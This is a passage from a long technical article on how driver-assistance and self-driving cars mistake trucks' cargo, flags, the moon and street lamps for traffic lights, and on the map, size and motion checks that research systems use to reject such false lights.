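Tesla's feature slows for traffic lights even when they are unlit, and a release note reproduced by Teslascope shows that it already did so in 2020, more than a year before the truck video. If the feature was on and the software treated the lights on the truck as real, the car should have started to slow. Jalopnik's writer, by contrast, thought it lucky that the truck was carrying traffic lights and not stop signs, which might have made the car stop in the middle of the highway.

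The feature may have been off. According to InsideEVs' copy of the launch note, turning it on limits Autosteer's set speed to the road's speed limit. Some western US states allow 80 mph on certain highways, but most roads have lower limits. On those roads, driving at 80 mph would suggest that the owner had not enabled the feature, unless the owner was pressing the accelerator or using cruise control without Autosteer. Tesla may also have changed the cap by June 2021.

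Alternatively, Tesla's exception for a car following another vehicle through a junction may have cancelled the reaction to the lights, because the truck carrying them kept driving ahead of the car. The exception covered green lights by June 2021, but it is unclear whether it covered unlit ones. The software might also have marked the lights as outside the car's lane and ignored them.

The lack of hard braking is therefore weak evidence that the software had recognized the lights as cargo. A setting, or a rule written for ordinary junctions, could equally have caused it.

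### Why software can't ignore unlit signals

The simplest fix, ignoring every unlit traffic light, would have cleared the false signals from the screen of the car behind the truck, but it would also make the car drive straight through a junction where the signals have lost power.

In many places the law requires drivers to stop at an intersection where the traffic lights are out. The city code of Olathe, Kansas, in *Vehicles Approaching or Entering Intersections when the Official Traffic-Control Signal Is Inoperable*, requires a complete stop before the intersection and then lets the driver proceed with caution when it is safe. If two vehicles arrive from different streets at about the same time, both must stop and the driver on the left must give way. Section 21800 of California's *Vehicle Code* also requires a stop. The details vary between states.

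Some dark signals do not require a stop. A pedestrian hybrid beacon, a crossing signal found in many American cities, stays dark until somebody presses the button, and drivers go past it while it is dark. Signals that control the flow of cars onto a freeway are dark outside their operating hours. A driver or a car therefore has to identify a dark signal's type and location before deciding whether to stop.

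Tesla's cars slow for every unlit light and ask the driver, so they don't have to make that judgement. If the light is a failed signal, this is close to what the law requires.

### When a detector has no word for "off"

The software also has to recognise when a light is off. Burnett, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Zeus*, describe this difficulty in a self-driving car that University of Toronto students built for a collegiate competition in June 2019. They trained the car's traffic-light detector on more than 17,000 images but gave it only two states, red and green.

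The competition included flashing red lights. The team planned to classify a light as flashing if between 35% and 65% of the last 20 detections were red. This required the detector to distinguish a lit light from a dark one, but its output for a dark light was "close to random".

Suppose the detector labels an unlit light red or green with equal probability, independently in each image, and the team's rule counts green as not red. The rule would then usually classify a light with no power as flashing and a flashing light as solid red. The light with no power would average 10 red detections in 20 images, and the rule would classify it as flashing about 88% of the time. A flashing light that is lit in half the images would get 10 red detections from those and about 5 more from the dark ones. That makes 75% red, which is above the range for flashing, so the rule would classify it correctly only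 about 17% of the time.

At a junction with no power, that first mistake would do little harm. Drivers in the United States treat a flashing red light as a stop sign, so the car would stop and then proceed, as the law generally requires at a dead signal. On a highway behind the truck, the same label would mean stopping in fast traffic. Zeus was partly protected from this because it looked for lights at the positions stored in its map.

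The team then wrote a separate image-processing routine to detect unlit lights, but it performed poorly when the lighting changed, and they did not use it at the competition. Only one challenge had flashing lights, so the car treated them as solid red and waited at most five seconds. Burnett and colleagues concluded that a detector needs to be trained with "off" as an additional state.

Tesla's software appears to have a category for unlit traffic lights, since the manual describes a specific response to them. Neither Jalopnik nor Futurism mentions the colour of the lights on the car's screen, so it isn't clear whether the software recognised that the truck's lights were off.

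### San Francisco without power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Social media users filmed Waymo's driverless taxis stuck at the dark signals with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's software treats dark signals as four-way stops, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in waves.

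The company does not say how many requests there were, but a hypothetical rate shows why a procedure that worked in smaller outages could break down. If one crossing in a hundred needs a check, a local failure with 50 crossings would produce, on average, one request for every two such failures. At 7,000 crossings there would be 70 requests, all on the same day and many within the same few hours, and each car would stand in the road until its request was answered.

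Waymo's cars may also have lost contact with the people who assist them remotely. The outage knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) discusses this risk. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, but either problem would leave a car waiting for an answer.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross more decisively. This is sensible because a single dark signal could be a failed light, a new one that hasn't been switched on yet or an inactive crossing beacon. If the power is out across the district, a failed light is by far the most likely explanation. The cars still need to check whether other vehicles are giving way.

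### When a police officer overrides the signal

During the outage, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. If an officer tells drivers to ignore a traffic light, they must do so even when it is lit, fixed to its pole and correctly marked on the map.

In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, one of them over intersections under manual traffic control. Claims Journal reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole US fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

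Because of the defect, a car that stopped for an officer's signal might not stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice. The affected software was older than an update of 17 September 2026, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The reports don't explain what the software did when the officer disappeared. It may have let the instruction lapse, as a tracker drops an object it hasn't seen for a while. Wu and colleagues' 15-image limit for unmapped lights lasts about 0.4 seconds at 36 images a second. A 12-metre bus crossing in front of an officer at 10 mph would hide the officer for about 2.7 seconds. A time limit that suits flickering detections would be far too short for a command to stop, which remains in force until somebody withdraws it.

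Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that driving is partly a social activity, in which people wave each other through and improvise when the lights fail. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light turns out not to be a police officer. The motion of the signal doesn't help answer that question, so the car has to judge the person's authority, perhaps from a uniform, a nearby police car or how other drivers respond.

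### Would more data have helped?

Max Little, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham and MIT, guessed on Twitter that the truck scenario was missing from Tesla's training data. Futurism quotes Little's conclusion that it will "likely be impossible to reach full driving autonomy just by recording 'more data.'" *Tesla vs. Stoplights* makes the milder point that such systems will never be perfect if their training data doesn't reflect reality.

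Little is right that more pictures of traffic lights would not have helped, because the software had already recognised the lights. Training on pictures of this truck could even make the software worse if somebody labelled its cargo "not a traffic light". The network might learn to reject unlit signal heads that appear in front of a truck, and trucks often wait beyond real signals. The label has to record both that the object is a signal head and that it doesn't govern the road.

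With such labels, and with video in place of single images, more data could well help. A network can learn from video that lights moving with the traffic can be ignored. Engineers could paste signal heads onto recorded trucks or create the scene in a simulator instead of waiting for trucks like this one to pass. The poor results on unlit lights at Toronto also came from a gap in the training, and Burnett and colleagues' remedy was to add the missing state.

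The harder objection is that there are so many kinds of rare situations. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 10,000 kinds and each turns up once in 10 million miles. A car then meets one about every 1,000 miles, and 100 million miles of recordings contain about ten examples of each kind. If there are a million kinds and each turns up once in a billion miles, the car still meets one about every 1,000 miles, but the same recordings contain examples of fewer than a tenth of the kinds. More recording would work well in the first case and very slowly in the second, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

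Jalopnik's writer expected Tesla to add a special case for the truck, which would work until a different-looking truck carrying traffic lights came along. That is a fair criticism of a fix based on the truck's appearance, but a rule based on motion wouldn't have this weakness, because traffic lights carried down a highway move over the ground whatever the vehicle looks like.

Little's prediction about full autonomy has proved less accurate than the diagnosis of the truck. By December 2025 Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, although its cars use detailed maps and help from remote staff as well as recorded data. The San Francisco outage strained the remote help most, because thousands of dark signals led cars to request it from the same staff on the same day.

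## Flags and business signs taken for traffic lights

In October 2020 a Reddit user called cyntrex posted a video from inside a stationary Model 3. The traffic lights on the car's screen kept changing from red to yellow and back. The video then showed two tall petrol-station flags ahead, with the word "Coop" in bold red and orange letters. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, attributed the error to the roundness and colour of the letters, and Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) attributed it to the two o's.

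The video shows the car's screen and the flags together, so the cause is about as certain as in the truck case. The AI Incident Database dates the case to 22 October 2020 and lists only one report on it, the Interesting Engineering article. Neither article gives the car's location, and the Coop name on the flags doesn't identify the country, because cooperatives in several countries use it.

The car was stationary and couldn't slow down, so there is no evidence that it reacted to the false light. Schrader remarked that the driver "clearly just needs to press the accelerator pedal", which assumes that the false light was holding the car in place. This is possible because Tesla's feature keeps a stopped car at a red light until the driver presses the pedal, but only when cruise control or Autosteer is on. Both articles mention Autopilot, but lights on the screen don't prove that the driver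 had turned it on.

### Why the lights changed colour

Schrader noticed that the lights flickered with the wind and came on when the flags were easier to read. The detections seem to have depended on the letters lying flat enough to show their round outlines, because folds in the cloth should have made little difference if the software had been reacting to a vague red patch.

According to the AI Incident Database, the word "COOP" ran vertically on the flags. Its letters, stacked in a tall, narrow rectangle, look much like the lamps in a signal head. American junctions usually have a second signal face, and software that looked for one would have taken the second flag for it.

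Interesting Engineering attributes the changing colour to the software picking up different colours on the letters as the cloth moved. A simpler possibility is that orange lies between red and yellow, and a classifier with no label for orange must choose one of them. If it scored an orange letter 0.48 for red and 0.46 for yellow (invented figures), a slight change in the light would be enough to reverse the order. The "yellow" of a real signal is closer to amber than to lemon, which makes the two labels even harder to separate.

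The orange sun over Seattle flickered in the same way in *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, and wind couldn't have caused that. So the flags probably would have changed colour on the screen even without wind, though less often.

A record of the last few colours would have shown that the flags, like the Seattle sun, weren't traffic lights. Position is another check. Red and yellow are separate lamps, and in an upright signal head the yellow one is about 35 centimetres below the red, so a bright spot that changes colour without moving isn't a traffic light of that type. Two signals that control the same lane also change together, whereas two flags in the wind would often show different colours.

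Unlike the growth test, these checks work when the car is standing still. But they depend on the flicker, so a steady red letter or amber shop sign would pass all of them.

### Other reports of signs

Few other cases are on record. Levin mentions owners whose cars mistook billboards and Burger King signs for stop signs rather than traffic lights. Green pharmacy crosses and amber shop signs could easily be mistaken for traffic lights, but documented examples are hard to find.

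The AI Incident Database lists three reports under the moon case, but the third, McFarland's 2021 CNN article *We tried Tesla's 'full self-driving.' Here's what happened*, doesn't mention a false traffic light. McFarland rode through Brooklyn in the back of a Model 3 and described braking that "can feel random", after which another car nearly hit them from behind.

Many drivers may never learn what caused a slowdown. The California owner of a 2021 Model S told NHTSA that the car had had phantom braking, or slowing with no visible cause, since the first day of ownership and through every software release. The owner wrote that most of the time it was "not possible to identify exactly what triggers the event". In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into similar complaints, which it described as "unexpected deceleration". That term would cover a car slowing for a shop sign or for a shadow.

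In May 2024 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto said that one of its L9 Pro cars had braked because its software mistook a truck pictured on a billboard for a real one, which led to a rear-end collision (Wu, 2024, *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says*). This wasn't a false traffic light, but one that made a car brake as sharply would create the same risk.

The lack of reports is some evidence that signs seldom cause serious trouble. A sign stays in one place, so if 20 Teslas a day pass a shop, they pass its sign 7,300 times a year, and local owners would soon learn of a sign that reliably stopped cars. The moon, by contrast, is only occasionally low, yellow and straight ahead of a given car. But signs could still produce many false lights that nobody reports, because most signs stand to the side of the road, where Tesla's cars are not supposed to react to lights.

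Errors at a fixed location are also easier to correct. Tesla tells owners that its traffic-light feature works best on roads that Teslas use often. In the thread about the sun, one owner wrote that the car took a couple of days to stop treating a "stop sign ahead" warning as a stop sign. The owner credited Tesla's fleet data but could not rule out a software update or a new map. Fleet data can still help with signs, because if many drivers override the car at the same spot, the company can look at what is there.

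### Why a sign gets past the motion checks

Shop signs are the hardest class of false light to reject because, like traffic signals, they stay in place, look larger as the car approaches, and may hang at the same height. The moon doesn't look larger as the car approaches, and the lights on the truck moved with the traffic.

The growth test can still reject some signs, because it also shows how big an object is. The distance formula assumes a signal head one metre tall, so for a taller object the calculated distance is too short and shrinks too slowly as the car approaches. The table uses the same invented 2,000-pixel camera as before, and the car drives from 60 metres away to 50.

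| Object | Real height | Calculated distance at 60 m | Calculated distance at 50 m | Apparent approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal head | 1 m | 60 m | 50 m | 10 m |
| Shop sign | 1.2 m | 50 m | 41.7 m | 8.3 m |
| Flag | 3 m | 20 m | 16.7 m | 3.3 m |

The relation behind the last column is

apparent approach = distance driven × (assumed height ÷ real height).

The car has driven 10 metres but seems to have come only 3.3 metres closer to the flag. If the software relied on its distance estimates, it would calculate that the flag was moving in the same direction as the car at two thirds of its speed. The speed comparison that rules out the truck's cargo would therefore also reject a three-metre flag, provided that the car was moving and the detector had marked the whole flag.

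The shop sign is harder to distinguish from a signal. An error of one pixel in each of the two measurements could change the apparent approach by about two metres, which is more than the difference between the sign's 8.3 metres and a signal's 10. Over 30 metres of driving, from 60 metres away to 30, the sign would seem to come 25 metres closer and a signal 30, with a measurement error of about 1.6 metres, so the software could tell them apart. This would be just in time, because a car travelling at 30 mph has to start braking about 30 metres before the stop line to stop comfortably, at 3 m/s².

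That calculation assumes every signal head is one metre tall, but a head with three 8-inch lamps is roughly three quarters of a metre tall, and one with five 12-inch lamps is nearly 1.8 metres. Unless the software counts the lamps, it must accept anything between those sizes, including many shop signs and pharmacy crosses.

A detector might also mistake a single letter for a lamp. A round letter 30 centimetres high is about the same size as a 12-inch lamp, so it would pass the size test at every distance.

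### Clues in the image

Software that can't reject a sign by its motion or size must look at what surrounds the bright spot.

A real traffic light has a dark housing, and often a backplate, which a coloured letter on a pale flag lacks. This is probably the best clue in daylight, and a well-trained detector should learn to use it without any special rule. But in a small image, the dark gaps between letters or the dark frame of an illuminated sign can look like a housing.

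In the hypothetical camera's image, a 30-centimetre letter is 10 pixels tall at 60 metres but only 5 at 120 metres, where a C, an O and a lamp look much the same. The car would have to come closer before the lettering helped. The Coop flags were legible in the video and the false lights still appeared, so the software either didn't use the lettering or gave it too little weight.

A three-lamp traffic light has red, yellow and green in fixed positions, and usually only one is lit. In the United States, several red and orange discs lit together in a column would therefore be suspicious as a traffic light. A check based on this would have to differ slightly in countries such as Britain and Germany, where signals show red and yellow together just before green.

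A light on an arm above the car's lane is very likely to be a signal, because businesses rarely hang signs there. But many European signals stand on poles at the side of the road, where petrol stations also put their flags.

A map of signal positions would bypass most of these difficulties, if it were complete.

None of these clues distinguishes an ordinary signal from a flashing yellow warning beacon, which may use the same lamp in the same kind of housing. Tesla's manual also lists bicycle lights, pedestrian-crossing lights and lane-availability lights among the things the car may or may not stop for. These lights are real, but many of them are meant for other road users.

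### Street lamps and tail lights at night

Darkness removes most of these clues. In *LightFormer*, Ming, Berrio and colleagues (2023) at the University of Sydney built a system that uses ten consecutive images to decide whether the car may go straight ahead or turn left, without first drawing boxes around the lights. They trained and tested it separately on daytime and night-time images from LISA, a public traffic-light dataset.

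With the same design and settings, the system was right about going straight ahead 99.5% of the time by day but only 45.1% of the time at night. Ming and colleagues explain that the outline of the housing disappears in the dark, leaving colour as the only clue, and that street lights make colour harder to judge.

The published percentages fit a night-time test of 257 scenes, 136 where the car could go and 121 where it had to stop. For going straight ahead, the first version got 116 right, while a system that always answered "go" would have got 136. The first version misread 75 "go" scenes as "stop" and 66 "stop" scenes as "go".

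Ming and colleagues then changed the last stage, which classifies a scene by comparing it with stored reference patterns. The first version had only one pattern for each answer, so every night-time "stop" scene had to resemble the same pattern, whether it showed an empty junction or a queue of tail lights. Accuracy rose to about 90% with more than five patterns for each answer and reached 96.9% with 20.

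The improvement is large, but it doesn't measure how much harm the street lights had done. The first version scored worse than a coin toss, which suggests that it had hardly learned the task. The improved system still made eight mistakes about going straight ahead, all of the more dangerous kind, in which it answered "go" when the car had to stop.

Ming and colleagues illustrate two night-time failures of the opposite kind, in which the system output "stop" when the car was free to go, as a false red light would cause it to do. One scene has many light sources, and the other has tail lights and street lights ahead of the car. The improved version made no such error in the test, so the pictures probably come from the first version or from images outside the test.

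Ming and colleagues thought this interference would be hard to remove by changing the algorithm, because the image has already lost the detail. They suggested taking a vote over successive images to suppress rapid changes. That would reduce flickering, but a street lamp, like the moon, is there in every image, so the vote could still produce a false light each time. With the Coop flags, a vote would similarly have replaced a flickering false light with a steady one.

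Tail lights are easier to reject than street lamps because they are lower than most car cameras. On a flat road they appear below the horizon, where an overhead signal cannot be. If the car ahead is moving, comparing speeds also rules out its lights. Street lamps are fixed and high up. In the hypothetical camera, a 30-foot lamp 50 metres away would appear about 310 pixels above the horizon, and the top of a 25-foot signal at the same distance would appear about 250 pixels above it. That 60-pixel difference is smaller than the 70-pixel shift that a two-degree error in the road's estimated slope would cause.

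A Tesla owner has described street lamps that produced false green lights. Many street lamps use blue LEDs under a phosphor coating that makes their light look white. When the coating fails, the light turns bluish or purple. *Purple Streetlights Are Seen As Green Traffic Lights*, a forum thread by RNHurt, reports that this had begun to happen to lamps at the corners of local junctions in Kentucky, and that the screen of a 2020 Model X showed extra green lights at almost every junction. The thread is undated, but one person who replied joined in March 2024, so it can't be older than that.

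Little seems to have changed except the lamps' colour. They stood on the same poles at the same height, and the owner noticed the false lights once the lamps turned purple. But the owner wasn't sure that the false lights were new, and a software update may have arrived in the same months, so the change in colour may not explain them. Green signals contain a good deal of blue, which helps colour-blind drivers distinguish them from red, so a classifier that must choose between red, yellow and green may find green the closest match for purple.

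RNHurt had rarely used Full Self-Driving at night and didn't know whether the car would react. Tesla's older traffic-light feature slows for green lights too, so a false green would usually only delay the driver. In a system that drives through green lights automatically, false greens could be far more dangerous than the false reds on the flags. If the software took the majority colour of all visible lights, as Schmidt and colleagues' simulator add-on does, four purple street lamps misread as green would outnumber two real red signals.

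## Systems that check a light's position, size and motion

Checking each light against a record of where the real signals are would rule out most of the shop signs and street lamps that pass the motion checks, whatever their colour or shape. Engineers call this record a map prior, and research cars have used one to find traffic lights for well over a decade.

### Searching only where a light should be

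Two papers from 2011 set out the method. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson) describes how Google mapped more than 4,000 traffic lights and then detected them from its cars during thousands of drives through intersections. The map stored each light's position in three dimensions and which traffic it controls. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues) describes Junior, a self-driving Volkswagen at Stanford University that crossed signal-controlled intersections in real traffic with a safety driver.

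Junior's software starts with a list of signal positions. It begins looking for a light at a distance that depends on the camera's resolution and the car's braking distance. It calculates where the light should appear in the image and compares only a small area around that point with a template of a traffic light. It then combines the result with earlier results, which it blurs slightly because neither the car's position nor the map is exact. The software takes the best-matching point as the light and uses its hue to determine the colour.

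On a highway with no mapped lights, this software would never have mistaken the moon for a signal, because the map limits its search to places that have real signals. Inside a search area, though, it can easily mistake other objects for signals because it always reports the best match, even a poor one.

Making the map already removes some false lights. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's method finds each light's position by triangulation. The camera sees the light from several points along the road, and the light must be where the lines of sight cross. Lines of sight to the moon are parallel and never cross, so there is no position to store. The same is true of signal heads on a truck that keeps a constant distance ahead. Triangulation is another form of the growth test, but it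 has no time limit.

Triangulation would accept a shop sign, because a sign has a position. Possatti and colleagues, whose self-driving car IARA drives in Vitória, Brazil, collect candidate positions with a laser scanner and then remove the false ones by hand.

### What the first systems got wrong

*Vision for Looking at Traffic Lights* (Jensen, Philipsen and colleagues, 2016) collected the error figures that research teams had reported. The two main measures were precision, the share of a system's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real lights that it reports.

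| System | Precision | Recall | Wrong per 1,000 reports | Missed per 1,000 real lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 | 99.65% | 61.94% | 3 or 4 | 381 |
| Stanford, 2011 | 81.46% | 77.98% | 185 | 220 |

We can't tell from the table whether Google's method was better, because each team tested its system on its own recordings. Jensen and colleagues complain that this makes nearly all such systems hard to compare. Reporting a light in the wrong colour also counts as an error. Junior searched only around mapped lights, so many of its errors were probably real lights reported in the wrong colour, and few can have been objects like the moon.

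Google's misses in single images matter less if the system detects the light in the next image. If misses were independent, a system that overlooked 38% of lights would overlook the same one in five consecutive images less than 1% of the time. In practice, repeated misses are more common because a distant or half-hidden light is often hard to see in every image.

The map also makes a missed light less dangerous. If the map shows a light but the car can't see its colour, the car can slow down until it sees green. Without a map, the car would drive on as if the junction had no signal. With a map, engineers can therefore set a high confidence threshold, which misses more lights but produces very few false ones.

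### Assuming red

Burnett and colleagues programmed Zeus, the University of Toronto's competition car, to treat every mapped light as red until the detector identified it as green. If several lights applied to the car, all of them had to be green. The software also smoothed each light's colour over its last ten detections.

Under these rules a false red has almost no effect, because the car was going to stop anyway. Only a false green is dangerous, and it would have to appear at every relevant light and last for several images. Zeus stopped at every red light in the 2019 competition. The car might have waited forever at a light it couldn't read, so the team let it drive on after 60 seconds. That was sensible on a closed course, but on a public road it could send a car through a red light.

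Zeus matched detections with the map by comparing their positions in the image and their heights, and it rejected any match more than the equivalent of 3 metres away. The team used a more explicit size test for road signs. A laser scanner measured the distance to the sign, and the software discarded any box that was the wrong size for that distance. This test works because the distance comes from a separate sensor. If software calculates the distance from the size of the box, as in the formula for unmapped lights, the size will always seem right. A laser often can't reach a traffic light, so the map has to supply the distance.

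IARA has a similar default but a tighter limit. It starts looking when a mapped light is within 100 metres and discards every detection whose centre falls outside a sphere with a 1.5-metre radius around the mapped position, as seen by the camera. It uses the closest remaining detection. If none remain, the car slows down and stops if necessary.

A low moon could still get inside that limit for a moment. Suppose a signal is 5 metres above the camera and the moon is 8 degrees up, straight down the road. The signal and the sphere rise in the view as the car approaches, so the moon is inside the sphere while the car is between about 46 and 25 metres from the signal. This is harmless as long as the detector also sees the real signal, which will be closer to the predicted position and will hide the moon completely at about 36 metres. If the detector misses the signal, IARA may read the moon as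 a red light, because its detector puts red and yellow in one class, but the car would have stopped anyway for a light it couldn't read.

### Weighing position against appearance

A fixed limit treats everything inside it equally, and a detection just outside it counts for nothing. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015), in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, replaced the limit with a sliding scale. Their system at the University of Oxford scores each part of the image by

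score = how much it looks like a traffic light × how likely a light is to be there.

The position factor falls with distance from the mapped position, and it falls more slowly when the car is less sure where it is. Suppose the moon gets 0.9 for appearance and a dirty real signal gets 0.5 (both figures are invented). If the moon is three standard deviations from the expected position, its position factor is about 0.01, and multiplying the two factors gives a score of about 0.01. If the real signal is half a standard deviation away, its position factor is 0.88 and its score is 0.44.

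The system also checks size. British rules fix the dimensions of signals, so the map gives the largest and smallest size a signal could have in the image, and the software looks only for lights in that range.

Barnes and colleagues tested the system on recordings of more than 30 kilometres of public roads around Oxford, with 102 different lights. They set the detector to find 99% of the real lights and measured its precision, the share of its reports that were right. Precision was up to 40% better with the map than without it, and up to 15% better than when the map only limited the search and did not affect the scores.

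They also simulated positioning systems ranging from an inertial unit that costs over £100,000 to a £35 consumer GPS receiver. Precision rose with better positioning, but additional uncertainty of up to 0.6 metres did little harm. Even using only the number of lights that should be in view worked better than having no map. The team did not test the system at night, when the moon and street lamps cause the most trouble.

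### Lights that are missing from the map

Zeus relied on its map having no major mistakes. Burnett and colleagues thought this was reasonable for a small area or a repeated route, but not for a whole city, where the car would have to look for changes such as new roadworks. Toronto's later system, aUToLights, therefore starts with the detections and then uses the map.

Wu and colleagues equipped the car with a long-range camera, which detects lights up to 64 metres away, and a wide-angle camera with a range of 30 metres. For each camera, the software compares every detected box with every mapped light. The cost of a match is

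cost = √(Δx² + Δy² + Δheight² + Δwidth²),

where each Δ is a difference in pixels between the detected box and the box that the map predicts. The cost is infinite if the two are too far apart or of different types, such as a three-lamp signal and a five-lamp one. The software then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

For example, a signal head one metre tall and 35 centimetres wide, 50 metres away, should measure 40 by 14 pixels in the hypothetical camera of the earlier examples. A moon 18 pixels across and 10 pixels out of place would have a cost of about 25, mostly because it is 22 pixels too short. The real light, 3 pixels out of place and 2 pixels too short, would have a cost below 4, so the system would choose it.

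The moon is then an unmatched detection, which aUToLights treats as a traffic light missing from the map. It uses the light's apparent size to place it on the road and, because traffic lights don't move, keeps the stored position even after it stops reporting the colour. On a moonlit highway, a car with this software could plausibly store a row of false lights along the road, much like the procession on Nelson's screen. This is a prediction from the published rules, as the team tested only by day.

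Under the lenient rule, a car accepts lights that are not on the map, so it will stop at a temporary red light that IARA would miss. aUToLights reports a mapped light only if a camera has detected it, so the car does not stop for a signal that has been removed.

On about 10,000 test images, the map reduced the average error in a light's position from 1.19 to 0.39 metres but left the accuracy in identifying its type and colour at 92.8%. Tracking lights over successive images raised that accuracy to 96.0%. These figures don't measure how often the system would report a light on a road that has none.

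### Following a light from image to image

Most of the systems in Jensen and colleagues' survey use tracking only to check that a detection persists. Some track the light by its appearance, but Jensen and colleagues point out that such a tracker uses much the same features as the detector, so it can't make up for the detector's mistakes. Tracking the light's position gives the software independent evidence.

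A 2014 system in the survey worked without a map. It estimated the distance to each light, tracked its movement relative to the car and rejected candidates whose position or colour was inconsistent. It had 99.38% precision and 98.24% recall on 75,258 images, of which only 19,083 contained a light. If the team counted by image, that means about 117 false detections and 336 misses.

Three quarters of the test images contain no traffic light, which makes this a fair test for false detections. An earlier version of the system, tested on different recordings in 2012, had a precision of 90.32%. The later version also adjusted the camera's exposure to the lighting, so better tracking can't explain all of the improvement.

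Wu and colleagues use a light's history differently, with a hidden Markov model that encodes the fixed order in which a signal changes colour. This statistical method infers the most probable true sequence from a series of unreliable observations. If the detector reads a red light as yellow in a single image, the model corrects it.

This is useful for real lights, but with the Coop flags the model would probably have output a steady red light, as would a vote over several images, and hidden the flicker that showed the flags weren't traffic lights.

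To reject the flags, the model would need to include the possibility that the object isn't a traffic light. Suppose the detector reads a red lamp as yellow 5% of the time, and an orange letter as red or yellow with equal probability. Ten readings that alternate between red and yellow then have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if the object is the letter and 2.4 in 10 million if it is the lamp, so they are about 4,000 times more probable with the letter. A real flag changes more slowly than a camera takes images, so the evidence would take longer to build up.

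### Four false lights, five checks

The table applies each check to the four kinds of false light, assuming that the car is moving. In the size row, a mapped signal is 50 metres ahead and every object except the moon is at the same distance.

| Check | Low moon | Signal heads on a truck | Three-metre flags | Fixed amber sign, 1.2 m tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in two images in a row | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
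| Map, unmapped lights ignored | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Size expected at the mapped distance (40 pixels) | Rejected (18 pixels) | Accepted if upright (40 pixels) | Rejected (120 pixels) | Probably accepted (48 pixels) |
| Growth and approach | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected if the detector marks the whole flag | Probably accepted |
| Order of colours | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

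The map check rejects all four unless one lines up with a mapped signal. Only this check reliably rejects the amber sign, because a sign the size of a signal passes the growth test.

Near a junction, checking position and size together works best. Suppose a truck 20 metres ahead is carrying a signal head whose centre is 3 metres above the road, and the real signal is 50 metres ahead with its centre 5.1 metres up. To a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the cargo appears 160 pixels above the horizon and the real signal 148. The 12-pixel difference is well inside IARA's limit, which is 60 pixels at that distance. But the cargo appears 100 pixels tall, and a signal at the mapped position would be 40 pixels tall, so a system that also compared sizes would reject it.

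Some newer systems don't use a detailed map. The language-model add-on that Schmidt and colleagues tested in 2025 relies on the last three images, and *TLD-READY*, from 2024, relies on the arrows painted on the road. This makes them easier to use in a new city, but they lack the only check that catches the amber sign. A system like Junior's would not have looked for lights in many of the places where the *TLD-READY* detector reported false ones in Karlsruhe.

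### When the map or the position is wrong

The main argument against ignoring every light that isn't on the car's map is that the car will run temporary red lights at roadworks.

If a road crew moves a signal 2 metres to the side, IARA will discard the real light and stop at a green. If they remove the signal and nobody updates the map, IARA will slow for a junction that no longer has one, and a driver would see phantom braking that no moon or flag had caused. A large map will always contain some errors like these. If one light in 100 changes each year (an invented rate), a map of 4,000 lights acquires 40 errors a year.

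**Errors in the car's position.** A sideways error moves the predicted position of a light by

shift in pixels = focal length × error ÷ distance.

In the 2,000-pixel camera, a 10-centimetre error in the car's position shifts the expected image of a light 50 metres away by 4 pixels. A 3.5-metre error, about what Barnes and colleagues assumed for the consumer receiver, shifts it by 140 pixels. Two signals at the American minimum spacing of 8 feet are only 98 pixels apart at that distance, so a car with ordinary GPS can tell which junction it is approaching but may confuse the signal for its own lane with the one beside it.

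Junior and Zeus avoided this by comparing laser scans with a stored map of the surroundings. Junior's sideways error was typically under 10 centimetres. In a test of the laser positioning that the Toronto team considered, no error exceeded 14 centimetres. The team's satellite positioning, by contrast, had jumped by more than 50 centimetres several times in a year and often lost precision among trees.

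Attackers can exploit a system's dependence on location, as Tang and colleagues showed in 2021. Shifting the car's estimated position 2.4 metres to one side moves the search area from one signal to its neighbour. A limit like IARA's would then exclude the correct light and accept the wrong one, which might be a green arrow for another lane. Zeus's rule that every relevant light must be green gives some protection against this, but a larger shift could make a system search where there is no signal, or not search at all.

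An empty stretch of map may mean that the road has no signals or that nobody has surveyed it. Unless the map records which roads the survey covered, the software can't safely treat a light's absence from the map as evidence that the camera's detection is false.

### How much Tesla relies on location

Tesla's manual mentions both GPS data and cameras, but the company has not published how Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control combines them. The filmed cases show that, at least in 2020 and 2021, the car could display a light that was not on any map, since no map could have listed the moon or the load on a truck. If the freeway owner's account of the red sun is accurate, the car could also slow down for such a light.

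The software may still use the map in a weaker way, by demanding more evidence for a light where the map has none. This would not make the car drive through every unmapped signal. Suppose that a detector's output is 100 times more likely to come from a real light than from something that resembles one, and take three places with invented odds:

| Where the car is | Odds of a real light before the detection | Odds after it | Probability that the light is real |
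|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with a mapped signal | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
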